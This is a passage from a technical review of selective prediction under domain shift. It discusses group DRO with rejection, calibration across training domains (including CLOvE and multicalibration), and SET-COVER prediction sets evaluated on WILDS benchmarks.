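With error rates of 5% and 40%, the condition requires the worst group to have at least eight times the density of low-confidence answers. Two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and these error rates give a ratio of less than four, so the classifier must fall below the reference at some threshold. The condition is easier to meet when the error rates are closer, so Jones and colleagues tried a training method that brings the groups' accuracies together.

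### Rejection under group DRO

Group DRO achieved similar accuracies across groups at full coverage. Rejection raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, at roughly the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, with small gaps on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst group's margin distribution also looked much like the average one, without the extra confident errors it had under ERM.

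Group DRO changed the margins as a by-product of training for similar losses across groups. In the Heidelberg experiment, group DRO gave no clear gain in accuracy inside the competence region on unseen domains.

There were a few exceptions. Accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups at about 20% average coverage, where the classifier answered less than 1% of their inputs. Jones and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 most confident examples from these groups had the wrong label. Accuracy also rose only slowly in two CivilComments groups, but the curve looked more normal once they removed comments that human annotators had disagreed on. Confident "errors" can evidently be errors in the dataset, which limits how accurate any competence region can appear at low coverage.

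The comparison between ERM and group DRO is imperfect because the two often used different training settings. On Waterbirds, weight decay, which penalises large weights, was 1 for group DRO and 0.0001 for ERM, and the learning rate was a hundred times smaller for group DRO. CelebA and CheXpert-device had similar differences. Strong weight decay can by itself limit how confident a network becomes on the examples it has memorised, so part of group DRO's improvement on these three datasets may come from the settings. MultiNLI gives the cleanest comparison because both methods used the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs, though ERM's failure was also mildest on that dataset.

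The CelebA result may depend on how well the developer tunes ERM. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% for ERM on CelebA after a search over settings, with the network chosen for its accuracy on the worst class. The ERM network of Jones and colleagues was below 50%. A network above 50% might well improve with rejection, although it could still lag behind the reference.

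Group DRO also has drawbacks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied it to an artificial dataset of squares on which a network misclassified nearly all minority examples. Group DRO corrected about half of them, but it lowered the confidence scores and, in one version of the dataset, the accuracy on the majority groups. Lower confidence is harmless if the threshold is set to accept a fixed share of validation data, as in the Heidelberg experiment, but it would reduce coverage if the classifier answered only when the probability exceeded a fixed value such as 90%.

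### Group labels and unseen groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, such as the background of each bird or whether a device is present in each X-ray. These labels make a large difference to worst-group accuracy. When they are missing, the version in *Change is Hard* treats each class as a group, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.1%, not far above ERM's 69.1%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for group DRO with the labels. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 68.3% without the labels and 88.9% with them.

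Deep feature reweighting (DFR) may let a developer use fewer group labels. It retrains only the network's final layer on data balanced between groups, and uses group labels only from the validation set. In the same 2025 comparison, its accuracy at full coverage is 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about level with group DRO. Jones and colleagues' argument implies that a network with such even accuracy across groups should also respond well to rejection, but that depends on its margins, and DFR leaves the features as ERM trained them.

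A more important limitation for domain generalisation is that every test group also occurs in the training data. Waterbirds has only 56 training photos of waterbirds on land, but they are enough to show that the background is misleading, and group DRO can give them more weight. A developer has no such examples from an unseen drawing style or hospital. *Change is Hard* found that existing methods improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations but made no progress when the test data contained groups absent from training.

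The makeup of a group seen in training can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the groups of Waterbirds but altered the mix of bird species within the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods, and by about 35% for one of the best.

The groups are also defined differently in the two kinds of experiment, which helps explain why group DRO succeeds here but not on DomainBed. Jones and colleagues form groups from label and attribute together, so the examples that break the correlation have their own groups, and a classifier that relies on the background has a very high loss on those groups. In domain generalisation, each group is a whole domain, so group DRO can miss a misleading correlation that holds in most examples of every training domain, as it did with colour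 in Colored MNIST.

### Changing the score or the threshold instead

To protect weak groups without retraining the classifier, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) changed the score from the logit gap to the maximum logit. They measured the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-covered group. On Waterbirds with species names and a target of 80%, the change reduced the coverage gap from 13–22 points to 4–6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

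This seems to be because the logit gap is large when bird and background agree. Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. With OpenAI CLIP and species names, changing the type of background moved the logit gap 1.67 times as much as changing to another background of the same type. The average of the two logits moved by nearly the same amount in both cases. The maximum logit combines this average with the gap, so it depends less on the background than the gap does.

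On the two-word texts, rejection by the maximum logit made the worst group slightly more accurate, whereas rejection by the logit gap had made it less accurate. On NICO++, however, the maximum logit raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for OpenAI CLIP it did no better than adding random noise to the logit gap. A developer would have to know which kind of dataset they had before choosing between the scores.

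A stronger network doesn't reliably narrow the coverage gap between groups either. Moving to a larger version of OpenAI CLIP raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.5% to 95.0%, but the coverage gap grew from 13.3 to 31.8 points when the logit gap was used as the confidence score. With LAION CLIP, moving to a larger version reduced the coverage gap from 22.0 to 9.1 points. Jones and colleagues focused on accuracy and left the fairness of coverage for later work, so a classifier could pass their test while answering far fewer inputs from one group than from another.

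Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using language models that answered multiple-choice questions with a target error rate of at most 10%. When the mix of question groups shifted, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. Setting thresholds for each combination of topic and difficulty, with broader groups as a fallback, eliminated these violations on one benchmark for two of the three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the same two models either answered nothing or still exceeded the limit slightly.

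Group thresholds require labelled examples from each group, at least 30 in this method, so, like group DRO, they are hard to apply to unseen domains. They also don't help when accuracy falls as confidence rises, as it did for the worst group on CelebA under ERM, because a stricter threshold for that group then makes its region less accurate. In that case, the developer can reject the whole group or train a classifier whose confident answers are right more often, as group DRO does when group labels are available.

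## Training for calibration across several domains

The 95% threshold in the Heidelberg experiment fixes the share of ID inputs a classifier accepts, but not its accuracy on them. Calibration would let a developer choose a threshold based on accuracy instead. If answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, a developer who wants 90% accuracy can accept every answer with at least that confidence. If this holds in every domain, the same threshold works for photos, sketches and cartoons. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed making classifiers calibrated in several domains at once. They aimed to improve accuracy on new domains, but calibration across domains should also make competence regions more reliable.

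### Why the threshold should carry over

Let c(x) be the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability. The classifier is calibrated in domain e if, for every confidence level p,

P(correct | c(x) = p, domain e) = p

Now accept only the answers with a confidence of at least t. If we sort them by confidence, each group's accuracy equals its confidence, so accuracy in the region is an average of numbers that are all t or higher:

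P(correct | c(x) ≥ t, domain e) = E[ c(x) | c(x) ≥ t, domain e ] ≥ t

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on both photos and cartoons, and the threshold is 90%. Among 1,000 photos, it gives 300 answers with 95% confidence and 200 with 90%. It is right on 285 + 180 = 465 of these 500, or 93%. Among 1,000 cartoons, it might give only 100 answers at each level and be right on 185 of 200, or 92.5%. Accuracy in the region stays above 90% in both domains, even if one is harder than the other.

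Real classifiers are only roughly calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the threshold lies at the edge of a bin, accuracy in the region can fall below average confidence there by at most the ECE divided by the coverage. With an ECE of 4% and a coverage of 20%, the shortfall can be up to 20 percentage points, so a small ECE does not rule out a large shortfall when the region is small.

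A classifier can be calibrated on the pooled training data without being calibrated in each domain. Wald and colleagues give the example of patients for whom a classifier outputs a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of them are ill, and in the other 95%. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, the pooled rate is 90% and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated, but it misses a 90% target in the first hospital. The difference also suggests that the classifier relies on something whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

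### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage. If 60% of patients are ill in every hospital, a classifier that outputs 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated in all of them, but a 90% threshold rejects every patient. Calibration alone can also favour a useless classifier in practice. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing checkpoints only by calibration error on the training domains picked the checkpoint from before training in about 95% of runs on Office-Home. Its accuracy on the new domain was roughly 2%.

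A classifier that is calibrated in the training domains may also be miscalibrated in a new one. The failure is easy to calculate in Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, while colour predicts it well in training but is misleading in the test domain. The classifier that combines both features as well as possible on the pooled training data has 94% confidence when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it follows colour with 65% confidence.

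| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often colour is right | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy at 94% confidence | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Accuracy at 65% confidence | 57% | 75% | 4% |
| Coverage with a 90% threshold | 65% | 70% | 30% |

With a 90% threshold, the region is more than 90% accurate in both training domains but only 25% accurate in the test domain. A developer who checked only whether each training domain met the target would miss the warning sign, which is a small calibration gap in each training domain. Per 1,000 images, the classifier gets about 14 fewer right at 94% confidence than it should in the first training domain, and 14 more in the second.

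Wald and colleagues point out that a classifier calibrated exactly in several domains is also calibrated in any domain whose distribution is a linear combination of theirs. The test domain here is such a combination, because it equals 8 times the first training domain minus 7 times the second (8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%). The calibration gaps combine with the same weights, so the shortfall is 8 × 14 + 7 × 14 = 210 per 1,000 images, which matches the table up to rounding. Exact calibration in both training domains would have left no shortfall in the test domain, but an error of 14 per 1,000 grew fifteenfold. This amplification can't happen when the new domain is an ordinary mixture of the training domains, with no negative weights.

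A classifier that uses only shape is calibrated in all three domains, so the developer can trust a threshold on its confidence. But its confidence is always 75%, so a threshold of 90%, the accuracy the developer wanted, would reject every input.

### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Lemma 1 of Wald and colleagues links calibration to invariance. They call a two-class classifier invariant if each output corresponds to the same rate of positives in every training domain where that output occurs. A classifier calibrated in every training domain is invariant. Conversely, a single remapping of an invariant classifier's outputs can make it calibrated in every training domain without raising its mean squared error in any of them.

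If 95% of patients with an output of 0.9 were ill at both hospitals, we could correct both by replacing 0.9 with 0.95. If the rate is 85% at one and 95% at the other, no single replacement works for both. Calibration after training can therefore correct errors that are the same in every domain, but not outputs whose meaning changes between domains.

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which calibration in the training domains guarantees calibration in every domain. There are two classes, and all features follow Gaussian distributions within each class. Some features are stable, with the same distributions in every domain, and the others are spurious, with means and covariances that vary. The classifier is linear, meaning that it converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability. The training domains must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two identical domains.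 If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, then its weight on every spurious feature is zero.

The number of domains matters because each one adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. With too few equations, a classifier can use a spurious feature and still be calibrated in every training domain. Suppose the class y is +1 or −1, equally often. A stable feature has mean 3y and variance 1 everywhere. A single spurious feature has mean y and variance 1 in domain A, and mean 3y and variance 2 in domain B. Let the classifier compute

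z = (stable feature) + 2 × (spurious feature)

and output 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) as the probability of +1. Given the class, z has mean 5y and variance 5 in A, and mean 9y and variance 9 in B. For a Gaussian with mean my and variance v, the log-odds of +1 are 2mz/v, which equals 2z in both domains because m = v. The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated in both, with an accuracy of about 99% or more.

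In a new domain where the spurious feature has mean −3y and variance 2, the classifier's accuracy drops to 16%. With a 90% threshold, it accepts 82% of inputs and is right on about 10% of those. A third training domain in general position, which the theorem requires when there is one spurious feature, would have excluded this classifier.

PACS has three training domains, enough for the theorem to cover a single spurious feature, while an image network may use hundreds or thousands of features. The theorem also assumes exact calibration and unlimited data, and a classifier with a constant output satisfies the calibration condition. Wald and colleagues regard their theory more as a motivation than a full justification, which seems right.

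### Three ways to get there

Their simplest method changes only model selection. The developer sets a minimum accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and recalibrates each network that reaches it. The developer then computes these networks' ECE on each training domain and picks the network with the lowest average.

A second method, robust isotonic regression, adjusts the outputs of a finished classifier. Ordinary isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases and maps each output to a better probability, by minimising squared error on the pooled validation data. The robust version minimises the error in the worst training domain:

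min_z maxₑ (1/Nₑ) Σᵢ ( z(fₑ,ᵢ) − yₑ,ᵢ )²

Here z is the curve, Nₑ is the number of validation examples from domain e, fₑ,ᵢ is the classifier's output for the i-th example, and yₑ,ᵢ is that example's correct class, 1 or 0. The curve can change the predicted class as well as the confidence, for example by mapping an output of 0.4 to 0.6.

CLOvE (calibration loss over environments) adds a penalty to the training objective:

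Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ rₑ(f) ], with rₑ(f) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − cᵢ)(aⱼ − cⱼ) k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Rₑ is the ordinary loss on domain e, m is the number of examples from it, cᵢ is the confidence of the i-th answer, and aᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function k is largest when two confidences are close, so the penalty compares answers given with similar confidence. If every answer has 90% confidence, k is always 1 and the penalty is the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. In the hospital example, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 in each hospital, whereas a penalty on the pooled data would be zero. With enough data, the CLOvE penalty vanishes only if the classifier is calibrated in every training domain. The constant classifier would also make the penalty zero, but the ordinary loss Rₑ discourages it.

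### Accuracy on Colored MNIST and WILDS

Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks on Colored MNIST with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE. Average ECE on the training domains correlated more strongly with accuracy on the test domain (−0.92) than IRM's penalty did (−0.59).

Selecting the network with the best accuracy on the training domains gave 11% accuracy on the test domain. Selecting by ECE gave 65%, but only when the minimum training-domain accuracy was set below 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. Raising the minimum further sharply reduced test accuracy. A developer would have to accept a network that scores about ten points lower on validation data, without knowing in advance that this is the right choice.

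Their larger experiments used WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. The table gives test accuracy with no inputs rejected, averaged over four runs. The FMoW task is to classify land use in satellite images, and its figures are for the worst region. For Camelyon17, they trained on tissue images from four hospitals and tested on a fifth. CivilComments doesn't test unseen domains, because its demographic groups also occur in training.

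| Dataset | Training method | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | ERM | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| FMoW | CORAL | 31.7% | 31.8% | 33.9% | 40.1% |
| FMoW | IRM | 31.3% | 31.8% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Camelyon17 | CORAL | 72.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| Camelyon17 | IRM | 70.9% | 73.3% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
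| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 71.7% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| CivilComments | IRM | 40.6% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 68.5% |

Calibrating an ERM network raised accuracy more than switching to a robust method. ERM with CLOvE beat every uncalibrated robust method on all three datasets. On CivilComments, group DRO started eight points ahead of ERM, but the lead disappeared after robust isotonic regression or CLOvE. CORAL kept a lead of about four points on Camelyon17, but this is weak evidence because the original ERM networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs.

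It is less clear that calibrating *across domains* produced the gains. Pooled isotonic regression, which ignores the domains, helped ERM exactly as much as the robust version on Camelyon17. On CivilComments, it gave ERM 13 of the 15 points that the robust version did. The gains on these two datasets may come mostly from moving the cut-off between the two classes. On FMoW, however, ERM gained 4.6 points from the robust version and only 0.5 from the pooled one.

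For the WILDS experiments, Wald and colleagues used CLOvE to train a new network with three hidden layers on the validation data, taking the original network's features as input. Their tables don't include a version with the same extra layers and data but without the calibration penalty, so some of CLOvE's improvement could also come from the additional training.

A later comparison is less favourable to CLOvE. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, tested it on PovertyMap, which involves estimating wealth from satellite images of new countries. The score is the correlation between estimated and true wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. With settings chosen on the training domains, CLOvE scored 0.46 and ERM 0.48. With settings chosen on separate out-of-distribution validation data, CLOvE scored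 0.51 and ERM 0.49. Wu and colleagues explain that the best weight for CLOvE's penalty depends on the shift, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

These results all concern accuracy or correlation over every input. Wald and colleagues show that networks with a lower ECE on the training hospitals of Camelyon17 tended to be more accurate in the new hospital. They don't report the ECE there, or the accuracy and coverage above a confidence threshold. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a threshold carries over to a new domain, although their theory gives a reason to expect that it would.

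### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness, extends calibration from separate domains to a whole family of overlapping groups. Let Y be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and f(X) the predicted probability. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every function h in a chosen family,

E[ h(X) (Y − f(X)) | f(X) ] = 0

If h is 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that the predictor is calibrated for patients over 60. But h can also be a weight, which is useful under covariate shift, where the inputs change between source and target but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. If h(x) is the ratio of the target density to the source density, weighting the source data by h reproduces the target data, so the condition means that the predictor is calibrated in the target domain. Wu and colleagues attribute this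 result to earlier work and show that, with a rich enough family, the predictor is also close to the most accurate possible in the target domain.

They then let h depend on the label as well, which covers cases like Colored MNIST where the link between a feature and the label changes. Multicalibration is equivalent to invariance when the family consists of the density ratios of the training domains. This strengthens Lemma 1 because it also covers approximate calibration. If the average squared calibration gap is at most α for every h, no relabelling of the outputs can reduce the mean squared error in any of the domains by more than 2√α. For example, a typical gap of one percentage point gives α = 0.0001 and a bound of 0.02.

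Wu and colleagues also prove that if a predictor meets the condition exactly for several functions h, it meets it exactly for all their linear combinations. The calculation with weights 8 and −7 relies on the same principle. A larger family of functions protects against more shifts but leaves fewer predictors to choose from. If the family includes h(x, y) = y and the labels are noisy, no predictor meets the condition. To choose h, a developer still has to guess which shifts will occur.

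### Whether calibration survives in new domains

Recent measurements show that calibration often gets much worse on a new domain. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, calibrated networks on source domains and measured the ECE there and on a new domain. On PACS, the ECE rose from 3.8% on the source domains to 22.3% on photos, even though the network had been trained on art, cartoons and sketches. For a network calibrated on ImageNet photographs, it rose from 1.5% on photographs to 55.8% on sketches.

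They also prove when calibration does carry over under covariate shift. For every output, the average true probability of each class must be the same for the source inputs that receive that output as for the target inputs that receive it. This is much weaker than requiring the images to look similar, so it can hold between photos and cartoons. Checking it requires at least unlabelled data from the new domain, which the developer doesn't have.

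*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for calibrating by domain. Ordinary temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on validation data. Yu and colleagues instead fit a temperature for each seen domain and train a linear model to predict it from an image's features, so each new image gets its own temperature, even if it comes from an unseen domain. In the table, RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with different kinds of corruption. The networks are ResNet-50s except in the ImageNet-to-sketches row, where Dong and colleagues used a large transformer.

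| Study | Data | Calibration method | ECE on seen domains | ECE on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | PACS, photos new | Calibration loss on source data | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | ImageNet to sketches | Calibration loss on source data | 1.5% | 55.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | RxRx1 | One temperature | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | RxRx1 | Predicted temperature | 2.9% | 5.3% |
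| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet-C | One temperature | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet-C | Predicted temperature | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Predicting the temperature cut the error on new RxRx1 batches by more than half, so information about differences between domains can help in an unseen domain. These shifts are probably milder than the shift from photographs to sketches, since a new batch of cell images resembles the old ones. The two studies also used different calibration methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of the shift.

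A predicted temperature never changes the classifier's answers, but it can change which ones a threshold accepts. An answer with 95% confidence may fall below one with 90% if the two images get different temperatures. The competence region could therefore improve or get worse while full-coverage accuracy stays the same. Yu and colleagues compared calibration methods on fixed networks, so their results don't show whether robust training would make the temperatures easier to predict.

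In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks for eight tasks, including tumour detection on Camelyon17. Calibration methods designed for shifts were not reliably better than simple ones. One method designed for shifts, which adjusts confidence by an image's distance from familiar data, helped substantially on mammograms but made calibration worse in the new Camelyon17 hospitals when combined with some calibrators. Single networks benefited most consistently from adding a few unrelated texture images to the calibration data and treating every class as equally likely for those images.

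Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ID data. This is a problem for a developer who has only ID data, because they can measure the loss before deployment but not the gain.

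## Prediction sets that aim at a fixed recall on every unseen domain

A classifier with a confidence threshold gives either one label or none. It could also return several labels, such as "dog or horse" for a crude cartoon. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) trained networks to do this. They aimed for the set to contain the right label at least 90% of the time for every class in every new domain. They also measured how often ERM and four robust methods reached this target with a single label.

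### Recall, set size and partial abstention

Let h(x) be the set of labels that the classifier returns for input x. The recall of a class in a domain is the share of that class's inputs whose set contains the right label. Minimum recall is the lowest recall of any class:

min_y P( y ∈ h(x) | the label is y, domain e )

Minimum recall can be low even when accuracy is high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tissue images show a tumour, and a network correctly classifies 70 of these and 890 of the 900 healthy images. Its accuracy is 96%, but its minimum recall is 70%. As *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) explains, the more common target for prediction sets weights each class by its frequency, so the missed tumours would hardly affect it.

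Returning every label gives perfect recall but no information, so the average set size matters too. With two classes, a set of both labels amounts to rejection. With more classes, a set of several but not all labels is a partial abstention, because "dog or horse" rules out an elephant but leaves the choice to a human. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, treat a single label as the most useful outcome and try to minimise the chance of any other set size. Average size doesn't show how often a set contains a single label. With five classes, an average of 1.4 could mean that 10% of inputs get all five labels and the rest get one, or that 40% get two labels and the rest get one. Coverage, counted as the share of inputs with a single label, is 90% in the first case and 60% in the second.

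High recall doesn't guarantee that the single-label answers, which make up the competence region, are reliable. Suppose a two-class predictor returns both labels for 800 of 1,000 inputs and is wrong on 100 of the other 200. Recall is 90%, because 900 of the sets contain the right label, but the competence region is only 50% accurate. If the predictor returned both labels for only 50 inputs, the same recall would mean that about 89% of the other 950 answers were right. A recall target is therefore informative about the competence region only when the sets are small.

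### Reliability over domains and over inputs

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an example of why a low average error may not be enough. One rule has an error rate of 30% in every domain. Another makes no errors in half of the domains but has an error rate of 50% in the rest. If the domains are equally large, the second rule has the lower average error, 25%, so ERM picks it.

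That is the right choice for someone who wants the fewest errors over all inputs. But if each hospital needs an error rate of at most 30%, the steady rule works in every hospital, while the uneven rule fails in half of them. With a limit of 20%, however, the steady rule would fail everywhere and the uneven rule would still work in half of the hospitals.

High accuracy over all accepted inputs can hide the same problem in a competence region, as it did for the worst groups under ERM.

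Dwork and colleagues analyse a method that picks the classifier whose largest error across the training domains is smallest, much as group DRO does with the loss. Suppose some classifier stays safely below an error limit τ in every domain, and the developer trains on n randomly drawn domains. With probability 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which the chosen classifier exceeds τ is then at most of order

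(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Here d is the domain shattering dimension, the largest number of domains for which the available classifiers can produce every possible pattern of success and failure. Success means an error below τ − α, and failure means an error above τ. The result is a theoretical argument for robust training, but it requires n to be much larger than d, and a benchmark like PACS has only three training domains.

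It also needs a single classifier that does well on every domain. Such a classifier may not exist when the correct label depends on the domain, as it did with the sentiment ratings. A prediction set can still work because it can include both labels.

### How SET-COVER trains a network to return sets

The method of Tsibulsky and colleagues, called SET-COVER, looks for the smallest sets that reach the recall target for every class in every training domain:

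minimise (1/N) Σᵢ |h(xᵢ)|, subject to Pₑ( y ∉ h(x) | the label is y ) ≤ γ for every e and y

N is the number of training examples, and γ is 0.1 for a target of 90%. Gradient descent can't solve this directly, because the number of labels in a set changes in jumps. SET-COVER therefore uses a smoother substitute:

1. The network computes a separate score s_y(x) for each class y, and the set contains every class with a positive score. A set can therefore have several labels or none.
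2. Training minimises the following loss, summed over the classes:

   Σ_{yᵢ≠y} max{0, 1 + s_y(xᵢ)} + Σ_{yᵢ=y} C_{eᵢ,y} max{0, 1 − s_y(xᵢ)}

The first sum penalises wrong labels in a set, and the second penalises right labels that are missing. C is a weight for each combination of domain and class.
3. Every 500 batches, and after each pass through the data, the algorithm measures recall for each combination and multiplies its weight by (1.9 − recall). If recall is below 90%, it also doubles the weight.

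All the weights start at 5. If recall for tumours is 70% in one patient's images, the weight rises to 5 × 1.2 × 2 = 12. If recall is 97%, the weight falls to 4.65. Making a prediction for a new input doesn't require knowing which domain it comes from.

Like group DRO, SET-COVER gives more weight to groups that do badly, and it treats each combination of domain and class as a group. However, it lowers a group's weight again once the group passes the recall target. The network can also reach the target by adding a label to the prediction set when it can't separate two classes.

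### The guarantee and its conditions

Tsibulsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear predictors, which include a label when a weighted sum of the features is positive. They assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain. The mean can vary freely between domains, but the covariance matrix can change only by a scaling factor. They also assume that the developer knows the exact recall in each training domain, and that training and new domains are drawn at random from the same population.

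With K classes and d features, the required number of training domains is of order

K² (d + log(K/δ)) / ε²

With probability 1 − δ, any linear predictor that reaches the target recall in all of these training domains will miss it in at most a fraction ε of new domains. For two classes, ten features, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 5,500 training domains, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The experiments used neural networks and 20 to 500 training domains, so the theorem does not cover them.

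Tsibulsky and colleagues show that, without the Gaussian assumption, no number of training domains is enough to ensure this kind of generalisation for linear predictors with two or more features. Their proof relies on domains whose recall misses the target by a tiny amount. Dwork and colleagues rule out such cases by leaving a margin α between success and failure. Their dimension is finite for linear classifiers on any family of domains. Applied to one class at a time, their result suggests that training for 92% recall, for instance, could guarantee 90% recall in most new domains, even if the features are not Gaussian.

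Both guarantees fail if the new domain comes from a different population. Zou and Liu (2024) point out in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* that the only way to guarantee a recall level on an arbitrary new domain is to always return every label. Their method assumes a limit on how far the new domain can be from a mixture of the training domains.

### ERM and four robust methods against the 90% target

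Tsibulsky and colleagues tested SET-COVER on four datasets from WILDS.

| Dataset | Task | Domain | Training domains | Test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | Tumour or no tumour in tissue images | Patient | 20 | 20 |
| FMoW | Three types of land or building use in satellite images | Area and year | 20 | 18 |
| iWildCam | Three classes of camera-trap images | Camera location | 80 | 40 |
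| Amazon | Star rating of a review, from 1 to 5 | Reviewer | 500 | 100 |

Some of these shifts are probably mild. The Camelyon images come from 43 patients at five hospitals, so a new patient may come from a hospital that also supplied training data.

They compared ERM with IRM, VREx, CORAL and MMD on the first three datasets. Like CORAL, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) penalises differences between the features of different domains. The table gives the share of unseen domains where the minimum recall was at least 90%, with the median minimum recall in brackets.

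| Method | Camelyon | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61% (91%) | 9% (75%) | 71% (99%) |
| IRM | 13% (17%) | 3% (22%) | 50% (88%) |
| VREx | 60% (90%) | 11% (82%) | 60% (94%) |
| MMD | 50% (48%) | 20% (84%) | 44% (78%) |
| CORAL | 50% (50%) | 18% (83%) | 68% (98%) |
| SET-COVER | 68% (95%) | 81% (93%) | 87% (100%) |

Tsibulsky and colleagues conclude that the single-label methods miss the target in most unseen domains. This is clearly true on FMoW, but ERM and VREx reached the target in most domains of Camelyon and iWildCam, and CORAL did so on iWildCam.

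Robust methods reached the target recall in more test domains than ERM only on FMoW, not on Camelyon or iWildCam. On FMoW, MMD had the largest lead over ERM, at 11 percentage points, or about two of the 18 test domains. The robust methods' advantage in median minimum recall is more convincing, since VREx, CORAL and MMD all beat ERM by seven to nine points. IRM's median minimum recall of 17% on Camelyon suggests that training failed, so that result is weak evidence about IRM in general.

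Tsibulsky and colleagues may also have made some domains too easy by removing every combination of domain and class with fewer than 100 examples. On Amazon, ERM's median minimum recall was 100%, which is implausibly high for predicting ratings from one to five stars. Many reviewers probably had only one rating left, so a network biased towards five stars would look perfect on a reviewer with only five-star reviews.

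### Whether larger sets explain the advantage

SET-COVER has two advantages over the other methods in the table. It trains for recall in every class, while the others minimise a loss that common classes can dominate, and it can return more than one label per image. On FMoW, its sets contained 1.12 labels on average in the median domain, or 12 extra labels per 100 images. If the three classes are equally common, raising the worst class's recall from 75% to 93% requires adding the right label for only 6 images in 100. The extra labels could therefore explain the whole improvement if they went to the right images.

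A test with a recall target of 80% suggests that larger sets do not fully explain SET-COVER's advantage over ERM. On FMoW, SET-COVER's sets averaged only 1.01 labels, yet it reached the target in 94% of domains, compared with 42% for ERM. Some empty sets may have offset larger ones in that average, but much of the gain probably came from treating the classes more evenly. A single-label network trained to balance recall across classes might achieve some of the same gain.

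An ERM network that can also return sets is a fairer comparison for SET-COVER. Tsibulsky and colleagues built such sets with conformal prediction, which uses labelled data to set score thresholds so that the sets contain the right label at a chosen rate. That rate is no longer guaranteed under domain shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that standard conformal sets contain the right label too rarely or too often even when the test data mix the same domains in new proportions.

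One version, called Pooling CDFs, sets each class's threshold for 90% recall on average across held-out training domains. Another, Robust Conformal, finds a threshold for each class in every training domain and uses the lowest. Each training domain then has at least 90% recall, so any mixture of them does too, but one unusual domain can make the sets very large. The table shows median minimum recall / median average set size / share of domains that reached 90% recall. These figures come from the main experiment, so they differ slightly from those in the comparison with robust methods.

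| Dataset | ERM, one label | ERM with Pooling CDFs | ERM with Robust Conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 93% / 1.00 / 63% | 81% / 1.24 / 33% | 98% / 1.79 / 93% | 96% / 1.05 / 71% |
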